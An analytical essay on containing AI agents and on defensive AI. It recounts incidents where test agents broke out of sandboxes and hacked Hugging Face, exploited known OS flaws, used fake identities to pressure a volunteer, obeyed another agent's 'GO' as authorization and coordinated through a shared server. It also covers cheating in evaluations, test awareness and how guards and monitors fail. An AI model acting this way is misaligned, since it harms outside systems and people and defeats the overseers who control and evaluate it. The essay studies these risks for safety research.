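In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the actions caused real harm, though it acknowledges that some nearly succeeded and were stopped because people were alert.

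No agent tried to escape AISI's sandbox, which protected AISI's own systems but left the rest of the internet exposed. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the exercise appear impossible without breaking the rules, but agents misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed.

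AISI's response was much faster than OpenAI's. The activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring flagged it on the morning of 28 July. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. AISI is adding monitoring that can block an action during a test, and it will require a specific reason for giving a test internet access.

### Poor engineering or growing capability

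Poor engineering may not fully explain these failures. The day after OpenAI's first announcement, the security researcher Thomas Ptacek wrote that an open-weight model from 2025, given suitable software, could have escaped from this kind of sandbox and broken into most networks. He wrote, in a passage Willison quotes, that the incident was "only surprising because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes". But this was a month before OpenAI published the details, so he could not consider how many previously unknown flaws the agents had found.

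The details mostly support him on OpenAI's security. Jason Keirstead, the chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told the technology news site The Stack that the agents did not need access to the package server, and OpenAI has since removed it from that environment. Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, criticizes the company in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) for doing nothing about the activity it saw in May. Green also points out that OpenAI rebuilt the server in July without fixing an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. On 19 July the agents used a publicly known flaw in the operating system to take over more of OpenAI's network.

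Independent experts quoted in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* were also critical. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, thought OpenAI should probably have found a way to air-gap the test. Stephen Casper of Harvard said the agents appeared not to have been well sandboxed or monitored. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, didn't see a wholly new method of hacking, but he was struck by the agent's ability to combine several flaws and keep going.

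That ability is the main evidence for the other reading, that the problem grows as models become more capable. Saxe said that OpenAI's test was "totally normal" and that people had run tests like it for years. The models had changed, and mistakes that used to be harmless now led to break-ins. AISI gave a similar account of its own decision about internet access. OpenAI's agents were also back on the internet within about a day of the evaluations resuming, which supports the same reading.

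A calculation shows how both readings can be right. Suppose a test environment has 20 flaws, any one of which would let an agent out, and a model has a 1% chance of finding each. If those chances are independent, the model will find at least one flaw about 18% of the time. A better model with a 10% chance of finding each flaw will find at least one about 88% of the time. To bring that down to 19%, engineers would have to remove 18 of the 20 flaws. Engineering that was good enough for the first model is therefore far from adequate for the second, even though the environment is no worse than before.

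The disagreement is then about whether engineers can keep up. A test by the security firm Trail of Bits provides some evidence. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the firm's conclusion that an ordinary virtual machine is no longer enough to contain an agent with strong hacking skills. The model tested, GPT 5.6-Cyber, broke out often enough to convince the tester of this. Virtual machines usually include many features that a test does not need, and any of them may contain a flaw.

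A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes what appears to be another passage about the same test. In it, the agent also tried to escape from Firecracker, a virtual machine system designed for security with as few features as possible. It froze the machine but did not escape, although the tester thought it might have with more time. Better engineering therefore still makes a large difference. The result is less reassuring for products such as Cowork that rely on standard virtual machines, but their agents normally do office work with safeguards on and are not trying to break out.

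Daniel Alabi of the University of Illinois makes another engineering criticism, reported in *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026). He thinks OpenAI relied on a risk assessment from the start of the test, when it should have reassessed the risk each time the agents gained a new ability. This fits the events well, because an agent becomes more dangerous when it gains administrator access to a server, even though the model is the same.

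Some failures may be unavoidable in systems this complicated. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls the Hugging Face incident a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that people should expect in complex, tightly connected systems. The term partly fits, because the message board grew out of shared credentials, impossible tasks and agents trained to persist, none of which was obviously dangerous alone. But that does not excuse the decision to let the evaluation continue after people had discovered what the agents were doing.

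Isolating agents one by one also does little good if they share a communication channel. In a passage Willison quotes, Green notes that OpenAI's agents were in separate sandboxes but still changed each other's behaviour by leaving instructions on the package server. He argues that email and shared documents could serve as such a channel for ordinary people's agents, and could let malicious instructions spread from one agent to the next like a computer worm. A company that wants to limit the damage its agents can do therefore has to consider them together, since any agent's access may become available to the others.

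Later reports are mixed. In September, weeks after describing its new controls, OpenAI caught another agent reaching a chatbot outside its environment, according to Green. During external testing, Claude Mythos 5.1 used a flaw in its sandbox to read files it was not supposed to reach, which Anthropic rated as low in severity. But in simulations that Anthropic built after its own incidents, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than Mythos 5 to leave its sandbox. Some of the simulated tasks were impossible to complete without probing or breaking the sandbox's boundary. The simulations measured how often a model uses an available way out, so they don't show how well a sound sandbox would contain it.

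## The argument that safe AI is needed to counter dangerous AI

Containment protects people only from systems that somebody is trying to contain. Many people think that safe AI will have to deal with the rest. In its strongest form, their argument has five premises:

1. Some dangerous AI systems will be outside any careful developer's box, because anyone can download them, because someone has stolen them, because they have escaped or because careless people built them.
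2. People without AI will be too slow or too few to stop those systems.
3. Developers can make an AI that is trustworthy enough to act as a defender.
4. With such AI, defence can keep up with attack.
5. Some person or institution can legitimately direct it.

If all five premises are true, beneficial AI has a role that containment cannot fill. This conclusion is fairly modest, since it leaves a large role for containment. It would also hold if the fourth premise were weaker, because a defence that prevented only half of the damage would still be worth having. But the argument is usually made as if the only alternative were people working without AI. That leaves out ordinary security software, and laws that might stop anyone from building the dangerous systems.

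### From active shields to "good AI"

The idea originally concerned nanotechnology. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler described assemblers, hypothetical molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. He suggested that researchers experiment with them in sealed laboratories. This would help prevent accidents, but it would not stop somebody elsewhere from building dangerous replicators on purpose. Drexler therefore also proposed "active shields", automated defences made of tiny machines that would work somewhat like white blood cells.

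People soon disagreed about whether active shields could work. On a mailing list in January 1999, Yudkowsky called them "a pipe dream". He accepted that they might stop malfunctioning assemblers, but he expected military ones to win every time. Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote the 2012 analysis of oracles, answered in *Re: Major Technologies* (1999) that an effective attacker and an effective immune system both seemed hard to build. Yudkowsky's distinction may also apply to AI, because an agent that has strayed from its task could be much easier to stop than one designed to attack.

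Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument in an interview that TIME conducted on 26 January 2024 and published the next month. He argued for releasing AI as openly as possible, so that progress would be fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". He continued, "And then it's my good AI against your bad AI." He said that if an AI behaved badly, whether by accident or design, smarter and better ones would take it down, just as police and armies deal with dangerous people.

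The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have if powerful AI were open to all. LeCun replied that many Americans also have access to very powerful weapons. This reply is only partly convincing, because an AI, unlike a person with a gun, could be copied a thousand times. It is also unclear why the good AI would be smarter. If the best model is open, criminals get it on the same day as everyone else, so the defenders' advantage has to come from something else, such as more computing power or better access to the systems they are protecting.

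After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar suggestion. Fortune (2026) quotes him as hoping that defenders will be able to use ten times as much computing power as anyone else to secure software. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, took a position closer to LeCun's, calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The two proposals could conflict, because it is hard to give defenders broad access without also giving it to attackers.

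Nouri (2025) makes a more detailed case in *To defend against malicious AI*. He argues that the United States has relied on denying its rivals advanced chips and on encouraging companies to build safe models. He calls the chip restrictions containment, which is closer to Suleyman's broad sense of the word than to the engineering one. He thinks neither policy can keep up with a technology that is easy to copy and repurpose. He wants to add "defensive AI" that learns what normal activity looks like and reacts to anything unusual, and he compares it to an immune system, as Drexler did with his shields. Banks already use software of this kind to flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds. A similar system could monitor an electricity grid for signs of an intrusion before any equipment was damaged.

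By September 2026, many AI executives and researchers considered more AI the surest solution to rogue agents, according to *The future is AI vs. AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026). One executive compared containing an agent to keeping a teenager in at night. Parents can forbid leaving by the doors and windows, but they would not think to forbid building a bulldozer and driving it through a wall. The executives hoped AI could help people design better guardrails.

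Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had just announced an open-source platform for monitoring AI agents and potentially quarantining them. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this approach, because AI that monitors other AI also needs chips. That is a reason to look for evidence beyond what executives say, though it does not make the approach wrong.

### Guarding, defending and research

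The people Bomey and Sabin spoke to wanted AI to create guardrails, investigate and stop rogue agents, secure computer systems and build safer training environments. This list combines three jobs: guarding a particular AI system for the company that runs it, defending the public against systems the defender does not control, and doing safety research, such as looking for better ways to train and test future models.

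A guard has great advantages because the company controls the system being watched. The guard may be able to read that system's written reasoning, delay its actions and switch it off. After the July incident, OpenAI ran its automatic reviewer on records of the agents' actions and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous ones. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests models that have access to tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It eventually wants a system that can stop severe problems without waiting for a person.

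A guard of this kind is part of a box. It is a more intelligent version of Bostrom's tripwires, and it limits the watched system whatever that system's goals are. Its success therefore does little to show that beneficial AI can do something containment cannot. That claim depends on beneficial AI defending the public.

The Hugging Face incident shows that a monitor that works well inside the company running an AI might do poorly at protecting outsiders from one. OpenAI's current monitor would have caught the agents in time, but only by reading their reasoning, which was on OpenAI's computers. Hugging Face could see only what the agents did on its own servers. It did not know which model was attacking or whose it was, and it had no way to shut it down.

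Hugging Face also found that some capable models were unsuitable for defence. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading models from commercial providers. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers. The blocked models were "safe" in the sense that they refused to help with hacking, but this also made them useless for investigating the attack. Hugging Face advised defenders to have a suitable model of their own ready before they need it, but did not conclude that hosted models should have no safeguards.

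GLM-5.2's success at this task does not show that it would be a good guard. It was reading a record of past events for investigators who could check its conclusions. A guard has to decide while the other system is still acting, and that system might be trying to fool it.

An AI that does safety research needs different strengths again. It rarely needs to act within seconds or enter other people's computers, so it could do much of its work under fairly tight containment. However, its mistakes may be harder to find than a defending AI's. If a defending AI reports a flaw in software, an engineer can usually confirm it, whereas a subtly bad training method might look good for years and affect every model that developers train with it.

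Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) point out in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that work on alignment often makes AI more useful as well as safer, and can speed up the development of more powerful systems. They want society to aim for a high ratio of progress on safeguards to progress on capabilities. An AI that doubled the speed of both kinds of research would leave that ratio unchanged, however good its safety research was.

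### Dangerous systems outside the box

Open-weight models provide the best evidence for the first premise, since their developers cannot control what people do with the copies. The best open-weight models have trailed the leading closed models by an average of only four months since January 2026, according to a general index of ability from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. That is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The gap in cyber capabilities is longer, at six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

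So open-weight models are not catching up, at least by the general measure, but a constant gap still means that each new ability becomes available to everyone a few months later. In August, OpenAI predicted that many external models, including open-source ones, "will soon reach comparable capabilities" to the models in its July incident. Epoch's gap of six or seven months would put open-weight models at that level in about January or February 2027. This estimate may be slightly too early, because the internal model mainly responsible for the break-in may have been ahead of the public models that Epoch compares.

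The incident also depended on computing power as well as capability. OpenAI's agents did an enormous amount of reasoning and pooled the computing power of separate test runs. A criminal who downloads an equally capable model still has to pay for computers to run it, though the cost may be quite low for some attacks. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

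An open-weight model can be dangerous without being misaligned. An AI that faithfully serves someone who wants to do harm is more dangerous than one that serves them badly, which Guest and colleagues call the "bad principal problem." They quote a tester who worked with an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to refuse harmful requests. When the tester pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named some. OpenAI never planned to release that version, but users can sometimes remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, as Perrigo explains in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (2026).

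The evidence about escape is weaker. The agents in the 2026 incidents reached other people's systems, but their developers and testers could still stop them by ending the runs. A model that had copied itself to computers elsewhere would be much harder to stop. There is clearer evidence of carelessness, since even organizations that specialize in AI safety left test systems connected to the internet and misjudged the risk.

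The premise is true if even one of these routes exists, so open-weight models alone make it true for AI that can help people break into computers. Epoch's figures do not show that it holds for the systems that worry people most, which would be far more capable than their makers and hard for anyone to stop. Nobody has released such a system, and perhaps nobody will.

### Prevention

The main objection to the first premise is that governments could make it false. Guest and colleagues suggest that governments could block malicious groups from using the large computing clusters needed to develop very capable AI, limit open releases of the most powerful models, and license the riskiest deployments. They also suggest that developers could protect their models' parameters better, so that reckless people could not steal them.

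*The Problem* (2024), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, predicts that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would most likely cause human extinction. It argues that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" could avert this. MIRI's researchers also think such an AI would very likely have the wrong goals. If they are right, a superintelligent AI built to defend against dangerous AI would itself be dangerous, so preventing superintelligence would be the only reasonable option.

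Nouri doubts that restrictions can work for long. He points out that China responded to limits on chip exports by developing its own chips, data centres and software. Huawei's chips were less powerful than Nvidia's best, so Huawei linked hundreds of them together. In one test, this system ran a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek better than Nvidia's H800 chips did. This is good evidence against relying on export controls alone, but weaker evidence against an international agreement, which would not depend on one country keeping chips from another.

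Restrictions also face strong political opposition. In July 2026, many AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models. Perrigo lists Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta among them, and says that OpenAI and Google signed later, while Anthropic did not. A US ban would not have applied to Z.ai in Beijing, and no law could recall the copies of GLM that people had already downloaded.

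Prevention therefore comes too late for today's open-weight models. It is much more promising for future systems, because training a leading model takes large computing clusters, which are easier to find than downloaded files. But governments would have to act quickly. If open-weight models continue to trail the leading models by four to seven months, rules that take two years to negotiate will take effect long after the release of open-weight versions of the models that prompted them. Slowing the development of the leading models would give governments more time.

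Partial prevention would also help, because the number of dangerous systems affects whether people can cope with them. An emergency team that can handle five serious break-ins a month does not need a defensive AI if there are three, but it probably does if there are 300.

### Whether people can respond in time

In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents first ran code on the company's servers on Saturday 11 July, and by the next day they had administrator-level access to several groups of its computers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites a Bloomberg report that the work took hours and would have taken a skilled human weeks.

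The agents also left far more evidence than people could comfortably read. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events, and an analyst who spent one minute on each would need about 283 hours, or seven working weeks. Analysts would normally use ordinary software to search and sort the records. Hugging Face estimates that such work usually takes days, but its staff did it in hours with AI.

AI also helped Hugging Face discover the attack by picking out related warning signs from routine security data. But the company says it detected the intrusion in the week of 13 July, so the agents were probably inside its systems for at least a day or two. Hugging Face afterwards changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that weekend staffing may have been part of the problem. AI detection does not help much if staff don't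 act on the warning until after the weekend.

OpenAI's delays also had more to do with organization than with reading speed, since its staff had already seen early warning signs. A faster monitor would have helped only if somebody had acted on its findings. AISI's staff could respond much more quickly partly because they controlled the agents' computers, which the victim of an attack normally can't do.

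Even a quick human response can be slow compared with an agent. OpenAI now allows its staff 30 minutes to check a very serious alert. In that time, agents working at the average rate of the Hugging Face attack would produce nearly 180 more events. Given that delay, it makes sense that OpenAI now wants safeguards that work as fast as the agents.

However, speed matters less if an attack fails at the outset. A computer that is not connected to the network does not need a fast defender, nor does one whose software has no flaw the attacker can use. Ordinary software can also respond instantly in simple cases, for example by cancelling a password after someone uses it from an unexpected place. In the AISI incident, a volunteer prevented one of the most serious attacks by refusing to approve some code. Nouri's proposed system for DNA laboratories would compare every order with a database of dangerous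 sequences, which ordinary software can do, although AI might be better at recognizing unusual combinations.

The evidence for the second premise is thus strongest for the period after an attacker has broken in, when people have to understand thousands of actions in a short time. It is also mostly about cybersecurity, and much of it comes from a single incident. Nobody has compared teams with and without AI in the same attack, so Hugging Face's figure for the time it saved is only an estimate. But the number of attacks could grow much faster than the number of people who can investigate them. Bomey and Sabin report that some security teams already feel overwhelmed, partly by the range of AI tools meant to help them.

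Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack, which required limited trust because people could check the model's conclusions against the records before they acted. Checking takes time, so the faster a defence has to be, the more authority people must give the AI to act on its own.

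## Whether a defending AI can be trusted

An AI that can stop an attack without waiting for a person can also do harm that way. The usual objection to relying on such an AI for protection is that it's circular, because people must already know how to make a good AI and how to tell it from one that is only behaving well for now. If they knew that, they would have largely solved alignment, which is one of the problems the good AI was supposed to help with.

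Defending AIs would still have a use if alignment were solved, because criminals could misuse open-weight models. But until it is solved, people who deploy a powerful defender may just be adding another dangerous system. The philosopher Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, divides the alignment problem into two claims: superintelligent agents might become able to disempower humanity, and they might be motivated to do it. An AI built to be strong enough to defeat a superintelligent attacker would probably be able to disempower humanity, so its safety would depend on its motives.

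The same worry applies to research. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) warns that an untrusted agent asked to help design safe superintelligence may provide code with hidden flaws that serve its own goals.

The objection is much weaker for modest jobs such as GLM-5.2's analysis of the Hugging Face attack. The circularity is a serious problem only where people can't check the AI's work in time or undo its effects.

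### Whether a narrower task is easier

The main reply is that a defender only has to be reliable at its own task. A guard only has to judge whether a proposed action would cause harm, which is a narrower requirement than a general assistant's need for decent motives in every situation. A guard that can only allow or block actions also has very little output, like the low-bandwidth oracle, so it can do harm only by allowing something dangerous or blocking something useful.

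If a company gives an agent more access because a guard is watching it, and the guard fails, the company may be worse off than if it had no guard at all. A defending AI can also do harm by blocking something. Disconnecting a hospital's server might stop an attack, or it might turn off something that patients depend on.

A guard with a narrow output may still need broad knowledge. To judge whether an agent should send an email, the guard may need to understand the contract under discussion, the law and what the company has promised other people.

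A defending AI also needs to be more reliable than one might expect. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 100 of them harmful, and the guard catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It will miss only one harmful action, but it will also raise 9,999 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms will be real. A company could make the guard less sensitive, but the guard would then miss more harmful actions. These figures assume ordinary mistakes, not an agent that is trying to look harmless.

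The narrower task therefore reduces how much people have to take on trust, but they still need to know that the guard is reporting its honest judgement.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

The most developed attempt to build such a guard comes from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

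Bengio thinks the usual way of training AI makes it a poor candidate for defending against dangerous AI. His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) explains that models first learn to imitate text by people pursuing goals, and then learn by trial and error to do whatever earns a reward. After training, they keep acting as if they were still being rewarded. Since some rewards depend on human approval, a defending AI trained this way might tell people what they want to hear.

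His alternative, which he calls Scientist AI, is a system that predicts and explains events but does not pursue goals. LawZero describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", the ways a system can act on the world. Scientist AI is meant to have a lot of intelligence but limited goal-directedness and affordances.

If a web page in the training data says that the earth is flat, the system receives the statement "someone wrote that the earth is flat". Only things like direct measurements, completed calculations and proofs go in as plain facts. The system then has to explain why people wrote what they did, and the truth of a claim is one possible explanation. This approach is meant to let the system learn from human writing without adopting the writers' beliefs or goals.

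Next, the system learns to estimate how probable a statement is, given its starting assumptions and all the data. The training scores these estimates against a fixed set of data, never against what happens after someone uses an answer. A weather forecaster trained this way would learn from past records and gain nothing from a forecast that persuaded people to stay at home. LawZero calls this property "consequence invariance". The system also keeps no memory between questions, so it can't carry a plan from one to the next.

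To use Scientist AI as a guard, Bengio and colleagues propose three steps:

1. The guard works out the plausible interpretations of a safety rule.
2. It estimates the probability that the other AI's proposed action would violate at least one of them.
3. If the probability is above a threshold, it blocks the action.

Suppose the rule is "do not destroy data that people need", and an agent proposes to delete some old customer records. The deletion might be fine if "need" covers only everyday use, but not if it includes use in a possible lawsuit. If the guard estimates an 8% chance that the deletion violates either interpretation, and the threshold is 5%, it blocks the deletion. Vague rules make the guard more cautious, which is sensible but could make it annoying to work with.

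*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), an earlier paper that Bengio co-wrote, gives a way to calculate a cautious upper limit on risk when several theories fit the data. The guard multiplies each theory's current probability by the chance of harm that theory predicts. It then divides the largest product by δ × P, where P is the probability it initially assigned to the true theory. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the real risk never exceeds the result.

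For example, let δ and P both be 10%. If the largest product comes from a theory with a probability of only 0.1% that predicts a 50% chance of harm, the limit is 0.0005 / 0.01, or 5%. An unlikely theory can thus block an action. However, nobody knows P, because nobody knows which theory is true. If the guard never considered the true theory, the limit does not hold.

### The blocking rule and who sets the threshold

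A more formal version of the rule comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which LawZero published in July as a safety case for the design. It compares the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing. Let p₁ be the predicted probability of a specified harm if the system goes ahead, and p₀ the probability if it abstains. The rule uses log-odds:

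logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The guard blocks the action if

logit(p₁) − logit(p₀) ≥ α

where α is the threshold. The safety case applies this to the predictor's own answers, which the guard can withhold, but the same comparison works for another AI's actions if there is a safe alternative to fall back on.

Suppose α is 0.5. If an action would raise the risk of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the difference is about 0.69 and the guard blocks it. If the risk would rise only to 1.2 in 1,000, the difference is about 0.18 and the guard allows it.

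Because log-odds measure proportional changes when risks are small, the rule can give strange results. Going from one in a million to two in a million also scores 0.69, so the guard would block it. Going from 10% to 15% scores only 0.46, so the guard would allow it, even though this adds far more risk. Designers can handle the first case by treating all probabilities below some floor as equal. For the second, they would need a lower threshold or an additional limit on absolute risk.

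Designers are supposed to set the threshold α conservatively, to allow for errors in the guard's estimates. They also set a separate limit on the total risk that the system may add over its whole period of use, and decide what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a definition of harm that could withstand a determined optimizer would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They reply that the definition does not have to be perfect, because it affects only the guard and their analysis, and the predictor is not trained to pursue it. This is a fair reply to concerns about the predictor's motives, but a guard with a poor definition of harm will still approve harmful actions, even if the predictor is honest.

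The rule also assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice. This is usually true when a chatbot answers a question but often false during an attack, when abstaining may let the attacker continue. According to the safety case, such situations need a separate analysis. A defending AI would face these situations, so this is a large gap if the aim is to protect the public. The design is better suited to guarding a company's own agents.

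### What LawZero has shown

LawZero's main result so far is a theorem about the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. "Dangerous" here means that the predictor would add more than the permitted amount of risk even with the guard in place. The theorem sorts all possible predictors into groups according to how far their answers are, overall, from the honest ones. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most

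C × R

If one predictor in a billion is dangerous and training raises that share by a factor of no more than 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

The argument is mainly about why C and R should be small. C should be small because consequence invariance means nothing in training rewards a predictor for causing harm. R should be small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one example, a guard watches a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm to 100 users requires 100 wrong approvals for each user. If 1% of predictors make any given error and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

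Bengio and colleagues offer that number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. They are right to be cautious, because a single flaw could produce all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a million generally underestimates psychological harm, the share that makes all 10,000 errors can't be much lower than one in a million. Training should make such a flaw less likely, since it has to include plenty of questions about harm. But nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors and show that R is larger than claimed, but failing to find any would not prove that R is small.

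LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that this design has no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The claim covers only the danger that the predictor develops goals of its own. The safety case leaves out deliberate misuse and honest mistakes, and it measures safety against what the data support. If the data contain no sign of a new hazard, even a perfectly honest predictor will miss it.

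So far LawZero has a theory and a plan for testing it, but no working guard. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and that its immediate aim was a guardrail companies could attach to existing models. Be Giant reported in November that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

Those products may differ considerably from the system in the theorem. The 2025 proposal was to adapt existing language models as guards in the short term and train a full Scientist AI from scratch later. An adapted language model has learned by imitating people, which is one of the things Bengio wants to avoid. It could still be a useful guard, but the theorem would barely apply to it.

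### Hidden goals and harm in small steps

Bengio and colleagues take seriously the objection that Scientist AI, as a predictor, may acquire goals anyway. A system that aimed for long-term accuracy, for example, might try to make the world more predictable. There may also be several predictions that would each come true if people heard them, so the system's choice of prediction would determine what happens.

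Their replies build on older work on oracles. The training rewards accuracy on a fixed set of data, so the system would gain nothing by making the world more predictable. Operators can also ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer, as with the counterfactual oracle. If several self-fulfilling predictions remain, ordinary software chooses among them using rules that people can inspect.

They also argue that hidden goals would make a theory longer, and the system halves a theory's initial probability for each extra bit. Ten bits of hidden instructions would therefore make it 1,024 times less likely. This is suggestive, but it assumes that goals always add length. If a goal-directed theory predicted the data better, the penalty might not be enough to rule it out.

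A system may also represent things internally that it does not express in its answers. Scientist AI has to state its explanations as sentences, and each sentence gets its own probability, so a false explanation should produce inconsistencies. Bengio and colleagues concede that this does not cover beliefs the system can't put into words. They argue that a dangerous hidden goal would still have to appear as a pattern of wrong answers about harm, so the argument again depends on how rare such patterns are.

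The other main objection is that many acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable result. Suppose α is 0.1 and an agent takes 50 actions, each of which adds 0.09 to the log-odds of some harm. The guard allows all of them. If the increases are additive, they total 4.5, which multiplies the odds by about 90 and raises a risk of 1 in 1,000 to about 8%.

LawZero acknowledges this problem in its safety case and suggests giving the system a total budget. With a budget of 0.5 for 50 actions, each action could add only 0.01. This would work if the guard estimates the increases well and they combine as expected, but LawZero has left the details for later. A company whose agent uses up its budget by midday will also be tempted to reset the budget, which would bring back the original problem.

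Even a perfect Scientist AI would not be a complete defender, since it only makes predictions and blocks actions. Bengio and colleagues suggest in their 2025 proposal that people may eventually need a safe superintelligent agent to protect them from a rogue one. They would use Scientist AI to help researchers find out whether anyone can build such an agent safely. Starting with Scientist AI is better than asking an untrusted agent, and it partly avoids the circular problem of needing a trustworthy AI to build one. But it is still unclear how people could trust the agent itself.

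### When two systems share a flaw

Another way to avoid depending on one trustworthy AI is to use several AIs, so that each catches the others' mistakes. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 10% of risky situations and its guard fails in 10% of them. If the failures are independent, both fail in 10% of 10%, or 1%, of those situations. But if the guard fails in 60% of the situations where the agent goes wrong, both fail in 6%. The guard's overall failure rate is still 10%, so testing the guard alone would not reveal the difference.

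A defending AI and the AI it guards against could quite plausibly fail for the same reason if both come from the same model. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude continued an attack partly because it discounted evidence that its target was real. A guard built from the same model might discount the same evidence.

There is good evidence that different models make related errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 language models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions, and all 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. If their errors were independent, the expected number of questions missed by all 37 would be about 0.02, even if each model missed 70% of the questions. The models also tended to choose the same wrong answer. If they had picked at random from the nine wrong answers, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one, but the actual share ranged from about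 23% to 100%.

The questions themselves may explain some of this, since a few of the 160 may have had mistakes in the answer key and others may just have been very hard. But hard cases matter most to a defender, and having several guards doesn't help much if they all find the same cases hard.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models give the same answer when both are wrong. Related models often did. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, also agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, which were about 22% of the questions in that test. More accurate models were also more alike in their errors. The agreement rate doesn't measure how often models are wrong together, so it can't supply the 60% in the example above. But the results suggest that buying a guard from another company may give less protection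 than it seems to, and that the problem may not go away as models improve.

Adding more AI judges has the same limitation. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a study of evaluation panels whose title, "Nine judges, two effective votes", summarizes its finding. Under the usual formula for correlated votes, n judges with an average correlation of r are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, so nine judges are equivalent to two when r is about 0.44.

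The 2025 Scientist AI proposal includes a second copy of the system to check the first. Because the system has no memory, two copies give the same answer to the same question, so Bengio and colleagues would instead ask the second copy whether releasing the first one's answer would cause harm. This is more useful than repeating the question, but a gap in the data that both copies learned from would still affect them both.

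### How current models behave

The agents in the Hugging Face incident influenced each other in ways that matter for any team of defending AIs. OpenAI describes an agent that wrote in its reasoning that it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. It paused, but then another agent posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and continued, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

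Other agents resisted. One declined to join the break-in, calling it "clearly unethical". When an agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another rejected the idea as manipulation of a real person. Some agents took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

These refusals are encouraging, since nobody was supervising the agents closely. But agents in much the same situation behaved in opposite ways, so knowing which model a defender uses is not enough to predict how it will act. A defender also has to do more than decline to join an attack, though perhaps nobody wants it to destroy things on its own initiative. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorized instructions, a trait defenders would need to work together safely.

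A defending AI may cheat by finding a way to score well without doing its job. If a company judges the defender by the number of incidents it reports, for instance, it can improve its score by reporting fewer. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports cheating in all of the institute's tests of what models can do.

AISI points out that cheating can also make the tests misleading, because a model may appear to have an ability when it has only exploited the task or its surroundings. A company might therefore choose a defender for its high scores and find out during an attack that it can't do the job.

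Cheating appeared in every set of tests, but that doesn't mean every model cheats often. Even cheating in 1% of runs would be much too high for a defending AI that can shut down other people's computers without human approval, though it may be acceptable for one whose work people review.

Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can also detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, good test results are a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

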